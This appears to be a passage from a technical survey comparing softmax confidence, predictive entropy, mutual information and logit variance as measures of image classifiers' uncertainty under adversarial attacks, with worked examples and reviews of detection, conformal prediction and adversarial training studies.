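The sum is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights. It measures how much the predictions differ, and it is zero for a single network with fixed weights.

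Suppose two passes over a picture both give cat and dog a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the average is 0.69, all of it expected entropy. If one pass instead gives cat 0.99 and the other gives dog 0.99, the average and its entropy stay the same, but the expected entropy falls to 0.06 and the mutual information rises to 0.64. This is because the passes now make confident predictions that contradict each other, whereas before, each pass was split evenly between cat and dog.

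### Why an attack can hide from both measures

Smith and Gal (2018) ask in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* which of these quantities should reveal an attack. They hypothesize that adversarial images lie far from natural images, in regions where the training data place few constraints on the network. Networks that fit the training data equally well should disagree there, so mutual information should be high.

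Entropy should be high there too, but it is also high on ambiguous clean images, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A detector that flags high entropy would raise false alarms on these images.

Their second argument is that an attack that raises the probability of one class takes probability from the others, so it tends to lower the entropy as a side effect. Because expected entropy cannot be negative, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. An attack that brings this entropy close to zero therefore brings the mutual information close to zero as well.

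Smith and Gal tested the first argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by blending pairs of digits in two ways. The first averaged the pixels, which superimposed the two digits and produced an image unlike any in the training data. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. Blending the compressed versions produced an intermediate shape that still looked like handwriting. Entropy rose midway through both kinds of blend. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant for the autoencoder blends, so only mutual information distinguished images unlike the training data from ambiguous ones.

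They also found that mutual information fails to flag some nonsense images. When they mapped it over the autoencoder's compressed space, they found regions far from any training digit where the dropout network was very confident about such images. It confidently classified one meaningless shape as a 2. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of these regions.

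Their second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the final layers of an ImageNet-trained network with dropout and averaged 20 passes. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of unaltered and randomly noisy ones, on the assumption that attacked images have higher uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller of two perturbation limits.

| Attack | Entropy without dropout | Entropy averaged over dropout passes | Mutual information |
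|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient method (one step) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information is useful here. Yet where averaged entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, flagging *low* entropy would have given 0.93, well above the 0.73 of mutual information. Like the reversed rule for confidence, flagging low entropy works only if the attacker continues the attack after the label flips. The attacks lowered the entropy but did not fully exploit the upper bound on mutual information, since the passes still disagreed more on attacked images than on ordinary ones.

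The experiment cannot show whether entropy improves on confidence, because it used only two classes. It also gives little support to the paper's claim that dropout networks are harder to attack. In all six combinations of attack and limit, the attack changed the label more often with dropout than without it. The basic iterative method at the smaller limit changed the label 90% of the time with dropout and 76% without.

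### Detecting attacks by high or low entropy

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, tested both assumptions about attacked images. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and attacked one network at a time with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They kept only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

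The one-step FGSM attack raised the entropy of both the attacked network and the ensemble's average. The entropy of the average and the expected entropy detected the attack best, while measures of disagreement did worse. PGD lowered the attacked network's own entropy but slightly raised the entropy of the ensemble's average, because it did not target the other nine networks. Measures of disagreement detected PGD best, and the attacked network's entropy did worse than guessing.

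When Schweighofer and colleagues looked for unusually low uncertainty instead of high uncertainty, the attacked network's entropy became the best detector of PGD. They do not offer this as a defence. The method requires knowing in advance that the attack makes the network very confident, and an attacker could add a constraint that keeps the entropy near its original value.

They expect attacks on the whole ensemble to give fairly similar results, since adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks. The cats and dogs experiment suggests otherwise, because the entropy of the dropout model's averaged prediction fell sharply when the attacks targeted that model itself. The ensemble's advantage may therefore depend on the attacker targeting only a few of its members.

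High entropy was a very good sign of attack in one speech recognition study. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) used PGD to make a recogniser of spoken digits output a sequence the attacker chose. Entropy separated attacked from ordinary recordings with an AUROC of 0.989 for a plain network and between 0.978 and 0.990 for three models that average predictions. Mutual information was less consistent, with an AUROC of 0.993 for an ensemble but 0.498, no better than guessing, for dropout.

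Entropy probably detected these attacks well partly because Däubener and colleagues took the highest entropy over all the time steps in a recording. An attack would have to keep the entropy low at every step to look normal, and theirs was not designed to do so. An image classifier makes only one prediction per picture, so entropy may not detect attacks on it as well.

### Entropy under a sliding mask

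In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across an image, classify each partly covered copy and average the entropies of the predictions. They flag the image as adversarial if the average is above a threshold. The method assumes that covering a small area should barely affect the classification of an ordinary image but may disrupt that of an adversarial one.

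The score has the same form as expected entropy, with covered copies in place of dropout passes. It does not measure how much confidence and labels fluctuate as the square moves, although the paper describes it that way. A network that gave a different label at every position, and was certain each time, would score zero. The corresponding mutual information would reflect these changes of label, but the method leaves it out.

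Li and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network with 96% accuracy. Using a 7-by-7-pixel square, the detector distinguished attacked images from unaltered ones with the following accuracies.

| Attack | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 85.5% |
| PGD | 76.0% |
| APGD (PGD with adaptive steps) | 75.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 62.5% |

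The order fits the earlier results on confidence, because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary while the iterative attacks near the bottom of the table go further. Li and colleagues found that images from these iterative attacks had entropies similar to those of unaltered images. The reported precision and recall imply that the detector flagged 81% of images attacked with the basic iterative method, but also 56% of unaltered ones.

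These accuracies are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold separately for each attack. A defender would have to choose one without knowing the attack. The detector also needs an accurate classifier. With an 18-layer network that was 80.8% accurate, detection accuracy ranged from 52% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The paper claims an advantage over adversarial training because the detector scores 76% against PGD, while adversarially trained networks still classify roughly 47% of attacked images correctly. The two percentages measure different tasks on different sets of images. The networks have to pick the correct one of ten classes for each attacked image. The detector's 76% is its accuracy over all images, attacked and unaltered, at sorting them into those two groups, and it doesn't recover the correct class of an attacked image.

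### Attacks on entropy itself

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty directly, either raising it to flood a human reviewer with unnecessary cases or lowering it to get a doubtful case past the reviewer. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops such attacks for Bayesian models. One kind moves the average prediction towards a chosen target, such as equal probabilities for all classes. Another moves the full predictive distribution towards a target distribution. Both need only samples of the model's predictions and their gradients.

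They trained a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, on MNIST and then attacked it. Before the attack, entropy was low on test digits and high on notMNIST, a collection of letters not used in training. By changing each image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance, they could raise the entropy on the digits so far that it was nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy on the letters was harder, but at the same limit it also nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two collections.

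The attack also made entropy less useful for deciding which predictions to trust. The researchers mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, kept the images with the lowest entropy and measured accuracy on those. Before the attack, this selected mostly digits and gave high accuracy. After it, accuracy was much lower for every share of images kept. The experiment shows that averaging over weights does not by itself protect entropy, but the network is tiny by current standards, so the result gives little evidence about the size of the effect in larger models.

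### Entropy in adversarially trained models

Adversarial training offers some protection against such attacks, even though it is designed to prevent wrong labels, not manipulated uncertainty. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measured entropy in 23 RobustBench models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They ran 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 test images from each dataset, once to raise the entropy and once to lower it. To lower it, they increased the probability of the class the model already predicted, so the label stayed the same.

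They also give a theoretical reason to expect higher entropy after adversarial training. Suppose there are two classes and the correct probability of the first is $z$. Ordinary training with unlimited data would make the model output $z$. Now suppose an attacker can shift the output by $\beta$ in either direction, with $\beta$ below one half. If the model outputs $\alpha$ before the attack, its expected loss after it is

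$$-z\ln(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$, which one can rewrite as

$$\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\beta)\left(z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The best output under attack is therefore closer to one half than the correct probability is, so it has higher entropy. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the model should output 0.74, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.57. The proof treats $\beta$ as a constant, but adversarial training changes how far an attacker can move the output. Ledda and colleagues point out that the proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

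Predictive entropy differed greatly between adversarially trained models. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, four of the models had an average entropy of about 0.6, with most images near 0.1. For another four, the entropies were spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.8. The experiment included no standard models, so it does not measure how much of this entropy is due to adversarial training.

Calibration on unaltered images fits the theory more clearly. Using a version of ECE that keeps the sign of each error, Ledda and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were underconfident. The most extreme was an 18-layer network with 85.7% accuracy, which was underconfident by 0.39, implying an average confidence of about 0.47. Even after the attack that lowered entropy, just five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models were overconfident on average. However,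 that attack did not change the predicted labels, so the result does not show that these models are underconfident when an attack makes them misclassify images.

Ledda and colleagues measured how much an attacker can change a model's predictive entropy. They took the difference between the highest and lowest entropy they could reach on each image, then averaged the differences. The averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 for CIFAR-10 models, excluding one whose gradients were too unreliable for the test, and from 1.35 to 2.27 for ImageNet models. They were only weakly related to robust accuracy. The model with an average of 0.34 had a robust accuracy of 52.5%, and the model with an average of 0.92 had 63.9%.

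Entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from images of classes the models had not seen with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84 for six models. Lowering the entropy of the unfamiliar images reduced the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them. For the sixth, which had the wide range of 0.92, the AUROC fell to 0.35, meaning the model was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than familiar ones.

### Prediction sets and entropy minimisation

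High entropy directly reduces the usefulness of conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels for each image instead of a single label. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true label, for example 90% of the time, and the method uses held-out images with known labels to set a threshold that achieves this. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Small sets are more useful, since a set of all ten classes always contains the true label but doesn't narrow it down.

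One common version adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the two predictions with confidence 0.60 need two labels if one other class has the remaining 0.40, and eight if nine classes share it equally. Predictions with the same confidence can therefore give sets of very different sizes, and entropy reflects the difference.

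*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a 50-layer network with a target of 90%. For standard models, the sets contained on average 1.03 labels on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. Under 100 steps of PGD, they grew to include almost every class. Adversarial training made the sets informative again. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) supports this theoretically, finding that expected sets under attack are smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training, provided that adversarial training raises accuracy under that attack.

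Liu and colleagues then compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES and with MART, which reweights the training loss. They also added the entropy of the model's predictions, multiplied by 0.3, to the loss of ordinary adversarial training so that training would favour concentrated predictions. The table gives the average number of labels per set under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Ordinary | TRADES | MART | Ordinary with entropy minimisation |
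|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.54 | 2.49 | 3.07 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 14.29 | 12.22 | 15.26 | 13.29 |
| Caltech-256 (257 classes) | 23.73 | 22.82 | 28.89 | 21.19 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 17.75 | 22.29 | 25.01 | 16.47 |

They report that TRADES and MART both produce higher entropy than ordinary adversarial training, and conclude that this enlarges the sets. MART did give larger sets than ordinary adversarial training on all four datasets, even though its robust accuracy was higher on each. TRADES gave larger sets only on the bird photographs and smaller ones on the other three datasets. This mismatch may arise because entropy was measured under PGD and set size under AutoAttack. The attack does affect set size. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the average set had 23.8 labels under PGD but 14.3 under AutoAttack.

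Entropy also does not measure where the true label ranks. If a model is confidently wrong, the threshold must rise to include the true label, which enlarges the sets for other images. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a second remedy, which gives more weight to training images whose true class ranks near the top but not first. On CIFAR-100 this cut the average set from 14.29 to 11.61 labels, a larger reduction than entropy minimisation achieved.

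Adding entropy minimisation to ordinary adversarial training produced smaller prediction sets on all four datasets. The sets also contained the true label slightly less often, though still more than 90% of the time, so part of the reduction came from losing unneeded coverage. A test on CIFAR-100 with an attack that maximises entropy gives a fairer comparison because coverage was almost the same, and average set size fell from 23.8 to 21.8 labels. Adding entropy minimisation to TRADES made little difference on CIFAR-100 but reduced average set size on Caltech-256 from 22.8 to 15.0.

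All of these results assume that the held-out images have undergone the same attack as the new ones. Otherwise, the guarantee can fail. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this, either by making the sets miss the true label or by keeping the label in but making the sets too large to use. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds the second kind of attack into training. Its method alters the images to maximise set size, then trains the model to keep the sets small while preserving coverage.

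The remedies Liu and colleagues tested made the prediction sets smaller but lowered the accuracy of the most probable label. This matters for Zhang and colleagues' claim about overconfidence because entropy minimisation deliberately makes predictions on adversarial training examples more concentrated.

Lower entropy can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) added an entropy term to the training loss on MNIST, which widened the gaps between the largest logit and the others. The networks became more resistant to attackers with full access to them, but not significantly more resistant to attackers without it. One would expect this result if the training had mainly made the gradients less useful to an attacker, an effect Croce and Hein found in a model with very large logits.

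## Logit variance

Softmax confidence and predictive entropy are both computed from a classifier's probabilities. Logit variance uses the raw scores instead. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and mean logit $\bar{z}$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (z_k - \bar{z})^2.$$

Logit variance is zero when every class has the same score, and it grows as the scores spread apart. The cat picture has logits of 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Like softmax confidence and entropy, logit variance depends on where the attack stops. In the earlier example of an attack on a standard model, it falls to 0.50 when cat and dog tie, returns to 0.67 after two steps, and reaches 4.67 after six.

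Logit variance is 0.67 for both a right answer and a wrong one because only the cat and dog logits swap between the first two steps. It doesn't depend on which class is true or which is predicted, so reordering the same scores leaves it unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues build their measure of overconfidence from this formula. Their Definition 1 averages the logit variance over adversarial examples and names the result adversarial certainty:

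$$\mathrm{AC}_\epsilon(f; S, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathrm{Var}\big(F[\mathcal{A}(x; y, f, \epsilon)]\big).$$

Here $S$ is a set of labelled images, $\mathcal{A}$ is an attack with perturbation limit $\epsilon$, and $F$ gives the logits of the model $f$. Only the attack uses the true label $y$, to raise the loss. The attack targets the model under study, so two models have different adversarial examples even for the same original images. Adversarial certainty therefore depends on the model, the images, the attack and the limit. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of PGD with $\epsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10.

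An image's logit variance has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average. Ten images with a variance of 5 each have the same adversarial certainty as nine with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 41.

### Shifting and scaling the logits

Adding a constant to every logit raises the mean by the same amount, so the differences from the mean stay the same. Multiplying every logit by $a$ multiplies those differences by $a$ and their squares by $a^2$. For any constants $a$ and $c$,

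$$\mathrm{Var}(az + c) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

Doubling the cat picture's logits raises their variance from 0.67 to 2.67, and halving them lowers it to 0.17. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ divides their variance by $T^2$. A model with lower logit variance than another may simply produce smaller logits, which makes its probabilities less concentrated but need not change any of its decisions.

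Some methods train a network to keep its logits small. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines a penalty on logit variance with masking parts of the training images, and uses no adversarial examples. According to *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024), whose own method works on the values after the softmax, critics suspect that earlier penalties on logits mostly hid useful gradients from the attacker.

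One can also write the variance as a sum over pairs of classes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j<k}(z_j - z_k)^2.$$

Logit variance is proportional to the sum of the squared differences between all pairs of logits. Ten classes form 45 pairs, of which nine include the predicted class and 36 do not. Logit variance can therefore rise because the logits of the other classes have spread out, even if the gap between the two largest logits has not changed.

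That lead is the logit gap, the largest logit minus the second largest. If the gap is $g$, the top logit leads every other logit by at least $g$, so the pairs that include it contribute at least $(K-1)g^2$ to the sum. This gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) \ge \frac{K-1}{K^2}\,g^2,$$

which is $0.09g^2$ for ten classes. A large gap guarantees a large variance, but the reverse is false. If two classes have logits of 10 and the other eight have logits of 0, the variance is 16 and the gap is zero.

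The inequality helps explain why logit variance can keep growing during training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that no finite logits minimize the adversarial training loss. The loss approaches its lower limit only as the true class's lead over every other class goes to infinity, which makes the logit variance go to infinity too.

Distillation removes this incentive to keep enlarging the logits. A student network learns to match a teacher network's probabilities, and the same paper shows that the student's best logits are the logarithms of those probabilities plus a shared constant. If the teacher gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest equally, the student's loss is lowest when that class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 81, or 4.39, which gives a logit variance of 1.74.

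### Other quantities called variance

Researchers who run a network several times with dropout often measure how much its output varies between passes, where high variance indicates uncertainty. High variance across classes instead indicates certainty. For example, if a network's logits for a picture are 4.6 for cat and 0 for dog, it gives cat a probability of 0.99.

| First pass (cat, dog) | Second pass (cat, dog) | Variance across classes, in each pass | Variance across passes, for each class |
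|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6, 0 | 4.6, 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 4.6, 0 | 0, 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the two passes predict different classes with certainty, and only the variance across passes reveals this disagreement. In the third row, both passes give every class the same probability, so the variance across passes is zero even though the prediction is uncertain. Logit variance is computed from a single pass, so it cannot detect disagreement between passes.

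A third kind of variation comes from changing the image rather than the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that applies a few learned transformations to an image and compares the resulting change in the logits with the change in the network's internal features. The transformations are tuned to leave the logits of unaltered images nearly constant, so an unusually large change in the logits suggests an attack. This measures how stable the logits are, and widely spread logits can be stable or unstable.

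Adversarial variance is easily confused with adversarial certainty. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the term in the sense of the bias–variance decomposition, to mean how much a model's predictions would vary if it were trained on different samples of data, not the spread of its logits. In the paper's experiments, students had higher adversarial variance when their teachers made low-entropy (highly certain) predictions on attacked images, and students with higher adversarial variance also showed more robust overfitting.

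One could take the variance of the probabilities instead of the logits. For $K$ classes, this variance cannot exceed $(K-1)/K^2$, which is 0.09 for ten classes. If the top logit leads nine equal rivals by 10, the variance of the probabilities is 0.0899. Doubling the lead to 20 raises it only to 0.0900, while the logit variance rises from 9 to 36. Zhang and colleagues' label-level variance also has an upper limit, because it measures the spread of the shares of predicted labels.

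Zhang and colleagues themselves use the term adversarial certainty for a second quantity. In their theoretical analysis of a linear classifier with two classes, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\left(2R^2 - 2R + 1\right),$$

where $R$ is the classifier's robust accuracy. This expression contains no logits, depends on the true labels and cannot exceed 1/8. It therefore differs from Definition 1 in more than the number of classes, and a theorem about it does not directly apply to logit variance.

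### The largest logit and the logit gap

Many studies of logits report the largest logit or the logit gap instead of the variance. Adding a constant to all the logits changes the largest logit but not the probabilities, so two networks with identical probabilities can have different largest logits. The constant doesn't change the gap, but the gap ignores all classes below the top two.

The logit gap has a geometric interpretation. A network's last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features plus a constant. In the space of those features, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, and the distance to it is

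$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two classes' weights. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the distance to the nearest boundary is proportional to the logit gap. An attacker changes pixels rather than features, however, and an image can be far from a boundary in one space and close to it in the other.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested whether images with larger logit gaps also lie farther from the decision boundary in adversarially trained models. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, mostly from RobustBench, they used the FAB attack without a perturbation limit to estimate the distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the nearest decision boundary. They then ranked the images by this distance and by logit gap, and compared the two rankings.

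In most models, the logit gap was strongly correlated with the input's distance from the decision boundary, with a correlation of up to 0.86. In these models, a small gap was a very good sign that an attack at 8/255 could change the prediction, and computing the gap took a single pass through the network. Two wide CIFAR-10 networks had much weaker correlations and many more false alarms, so a small gap is a useful warning only in models where someone has checked that the correlation is strong.

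Ngnawé and colleagues also proved that a threshold on the gap can perfectly separate vulnerable images from robust ones at every perturbation limit if and only if the two rankings are identical. Only the order of the gaps matters, so rescaling a model's logits does not change whether the gap can separate the images. The result does not automatically extend to logit variance. In the example with two logits of 10 and eight of 0, the image lies on a decision boundary, but its logit variance is 16.

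### Logits after confidence reaches 100%

Standard classifiers reach extreme confidence even on ordinary images. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing others from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for its CIFAR-10 network. The logit gap still varied greatly between images, from 3.9 at the 10th percentile to 14.4 at the median and 21.0 at the 90th. By the inequality above, the logit variance was at least 1.4, 18.7 and 39.7 at these points.

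In exact arithmetic, softmax confidence is always below one. In the common 32-bit format, however, it rounds to exactly one when the largest logit exceeds the second largest by about 17 or more and the other logits are too small to matter. In the *ADS-C* network, at least a tenth of the images have gaps large enough for this to happen, so confidence cannot rank those images.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, made 1,000 adversarial examples against a 50-layer ImageNet network with each of two attacks, the basic iterative method and C&W. Each attack ran for 100 steps toward a chosen wrong class. The network's confidence in that class reached 100% after a few steps, but the largest logit kept growing, especially under C&W. In one case, the network classified three altered versions of an arctic fox image as a radio with 100%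 confidence, although their logits were very different.

They call such images over-optimised and propose detecting them by their unusually large logits. For each class, they take the largest logit of every correctly classified training image and find the interquartile range of these values, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. An image is suspicious if its largest logit exceeds the 75th percentile by more than a set multiple of that range. A multiple of 1.5 wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.7% of genuine images across five combinations of dataset and network, and a multiple of 5 flagged none.

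The thresholds must be set separately for each class and network because the typical size of the logits varied widely. Two ImageNet networks had very different logit distributions on the same photographs. An attacker can also evade the method by stopping before the logits become unusual.

Adversarial examples can have smaller maximum logits than correctly classified images, as Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) found on MNIST in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*. In their network, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits. For adversarial images that the network misclassified, it averaged 10.8 under the basic iterative method, 8.8 under FGSM and 3.4 under DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary. A detector that flags only unusually large logits would miss most of these images.

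Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that it is easier for an attack to lower the logits of the other classes than to raise the logit of the wrong class. They found that both the largest and smallest logits fell. The spread between them may have changed much less than either did, so their figures do not show whether logit variance fell.

They also found that the average of the ten logits was higher for correctly classified digits than for any kind of misclassified image. The softmax and logit variance both discard this average, so logit variance also lacks some of the information that the softmax removes.

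To use all of the information in the logits, Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small network to predict from them whether a classification was correct. They compared its predictions with softmax confidence on a wide 28-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified ordinary images from misclassified attacked ones.

| Attack | Softmax confidence | Small network using the logits |
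|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| FGSM | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first row, flagging high confidence instead of low confidence would have given 0.86, so most of the large apparent advantage for logits could come from the small network learning that this attack makes the classifier more confident. The network also trained on examples of all three attacks, so the experiment does not show how well it would detect a new one. Under DeepFool, plain confidence worked better.

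### Logits in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes the size of the logits and how they vary between images. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared standard and adversarially trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training three of each kind. For most comparisons they used the adversarially trained network from epoch 40, which correctly classified 74.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 41.5% under the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The standard network scored 94.5% and 0%.

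The largest logit was much lower on average in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard ones, and its distribution had a long tail towards high values rather than being nearly symmetric. The logit gaps were also smaller, with many close to zero and few above five. Seguin and colleagues did not measure logit variance. Smaller gaps make a lower variance possible but do not guarantee it, because the logits of the losing classes could still be far apart.

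Within an adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps were much more likely to withstand an attack, even though robust networks have smaller gaps on average. Both findings hold because robustness depends on the size of the gap relative to how much an attack can change it. Suppose an attack can reduce the gap by 30 in a standard network but only by 3 in a robust one. An image with a gap of 14 is then vulnerable in the standard network. In the robust network, a gap of 4 is enough to protect an image, but a gap of 2 is not. Larger gaps are therefore safer within each network, but comparing gaps between the two is misleading.

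The networks also differed in which images they were confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by softmax confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the maximum possible difference. They found that 11.8% of images differed this much between standard and adversarially trained networks, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds. Ranking the images by their logits gave similar results. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number would not change this ranking, so the two kinds of network differ in more than the scale of their logits.

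Late in adversarial training, the largest logits rose again on the training images. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, the distributions of the largest logit and the gap came to resemble those of a standard network. On the test images, both distributions stayed low and skewed. Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting in the same period, and Zhang and colleagues found that, on training images, their last model had higher adversarial certainty than their best model. The two studies of logits used the same learning-rate schedule, so they may well describe the same change. If so, high logit variance on training examples does not imply high variance on new images.

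Seguin and colleagues then asked what in the logits makes a network robust. They trained student networks on unaltered images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained teacher. A student trained with the teacher from epoch 20 reached a robust accuracy of nearly 40%. The teacher from epoch 200 was still robust, but its student's robust accuracy was 0%. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to the later teacher's large logit gaps on the training images, since the student was trained only on those logits.

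Students generally became more robust when they learned from the teacher's logits than from its probabilities. The difference was 25 percentage points with a teacher from epoch 100. This is further evidence that the softmax makes some useful information harder to recover, although Seguin and colleagues point out that raising the temperature probably has a similar effect to using logits.

Their most informative experiment for logit variance reassigned the teacher's logits among the classes. Each image kept the same ten logit values, so the variance, gap, entropy and softmax confidence of the teacher's outputs did not change. The table shows how the students performed on CIFAR-10.

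| Logits given to the student | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The robust teacher's own logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top class kept, other nine logits shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| As above, with the teacher's wrong predictions corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Values from the robust teacher, class order from a standard teacher | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the lower nine logits removed more than half of the student's robustness. Using a standard teacher's class order removed all of it, even though every target kept the same spread. In a related test, the students kept at least 99% of their robustness only when the teacher's seven largest logits were in the right places.

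The experiment controlled the variance of the targets, but the variance of the students' own logits was not reported and may have differed. Even so, the experiment shows that training a network towards a robust model's logit variance is not enough to make it robust. The network also has to learn which wrong classes each image resembles, and logit variance contains no information about that.

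## How the three measures are related and where they disagree

A classifier's logits determine its softmax confidence, predictive entropy and logit variance, so the three often move together. If one logit rises further above nine equal ones, confidence and variance rise and entropy falls. Zhang and colleagues describe all three as ways to capture how certain a model is, and they chose variance for its results in training. But the measures can rank the same predictions very differently, as these five predictions over ten classes show.

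| Case | Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Logit variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one 10, nine 0 | 0.9996 | 0.0045 | 9 |
| B | five 3, five −3 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 9 |
| C | one 20, nine 0 | 0.99999998 | 0.0000004 | 36 |
| D | two 0, eight −10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 16 |
| E | one 2.197, nine 0 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.43 |

Cases A and B have the same logit variance, although A is almost certain of one class and B has a five-way tie. Doubling A's top logit gives C, which has four times A's variance and practically the same confidence. D and E have the same confidence to two decimal places, but D has 37 times the variance. Confidence and entropy give opposite rankings for B and E. E has the higher confidence, but B has the lower entropy because half its classes have almost no probability.

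Case D resembles the result of an attack that stops at the decision boundary, with two classes tied and the others far behind. Seguin and colleagues found some evidence that real predictions tend to resemble this case. For each true class, they ranked the classes by their average logits on correctly classified images. Standard networks often misclassified images as the second-ranked class, while the errors of adversarially trained networks were spread over a slightly broader set of classes.

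### Predictions close to uniform

Entropy and logit variance agree closely when all the logits are nearly equal. Write $\delta_k = z_k - \bar{z}$ for the distance of each logit from the mean. These distances sum to zero, and their average square is the logit variance. For small distances, $e^{\delta_k}$ is about $1 + \delta_k + \delta_k^2/2$, and adding this up over the $K$ classes gives $K(1 + \mathrm{Var}(z)/2)$. The log probabilities are therefore

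$$\ln p_k \approx \delta_k - \ln K - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

Entropy is minus the average of these, weighted by probability:

$$H(p) \approx \ln K + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(z) - \sum_k p_k\delta_k.$$

Since $p_k$ is about $(1+\delta_k)/K$, the last sum is about $\mathrm{Var}(z)$, which leaves

$$H(p) \approx \ln K - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) derives this for attention, the step in a transformer where a softmax sets the weight of each part of the input. It shows that the error is of the order of the cube of the largest distance from the mean.

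Even when the logits are close together, confidence behaves differently from variance and entropy. It is about $(1 + \max_k \delta_k)/K$, so it depends on how far the largest logit is above the mean, not on the average squared distance from the mean. For example, the variance of ten logits is 0.09 if five are 0.3 and five are −0.3, and also if one is 1 and nine are 0. The entropy formula gives 2.26 in both cases. The true entropies are 2.26 and 2.23, but the confidences are 0.13 and 0.23.

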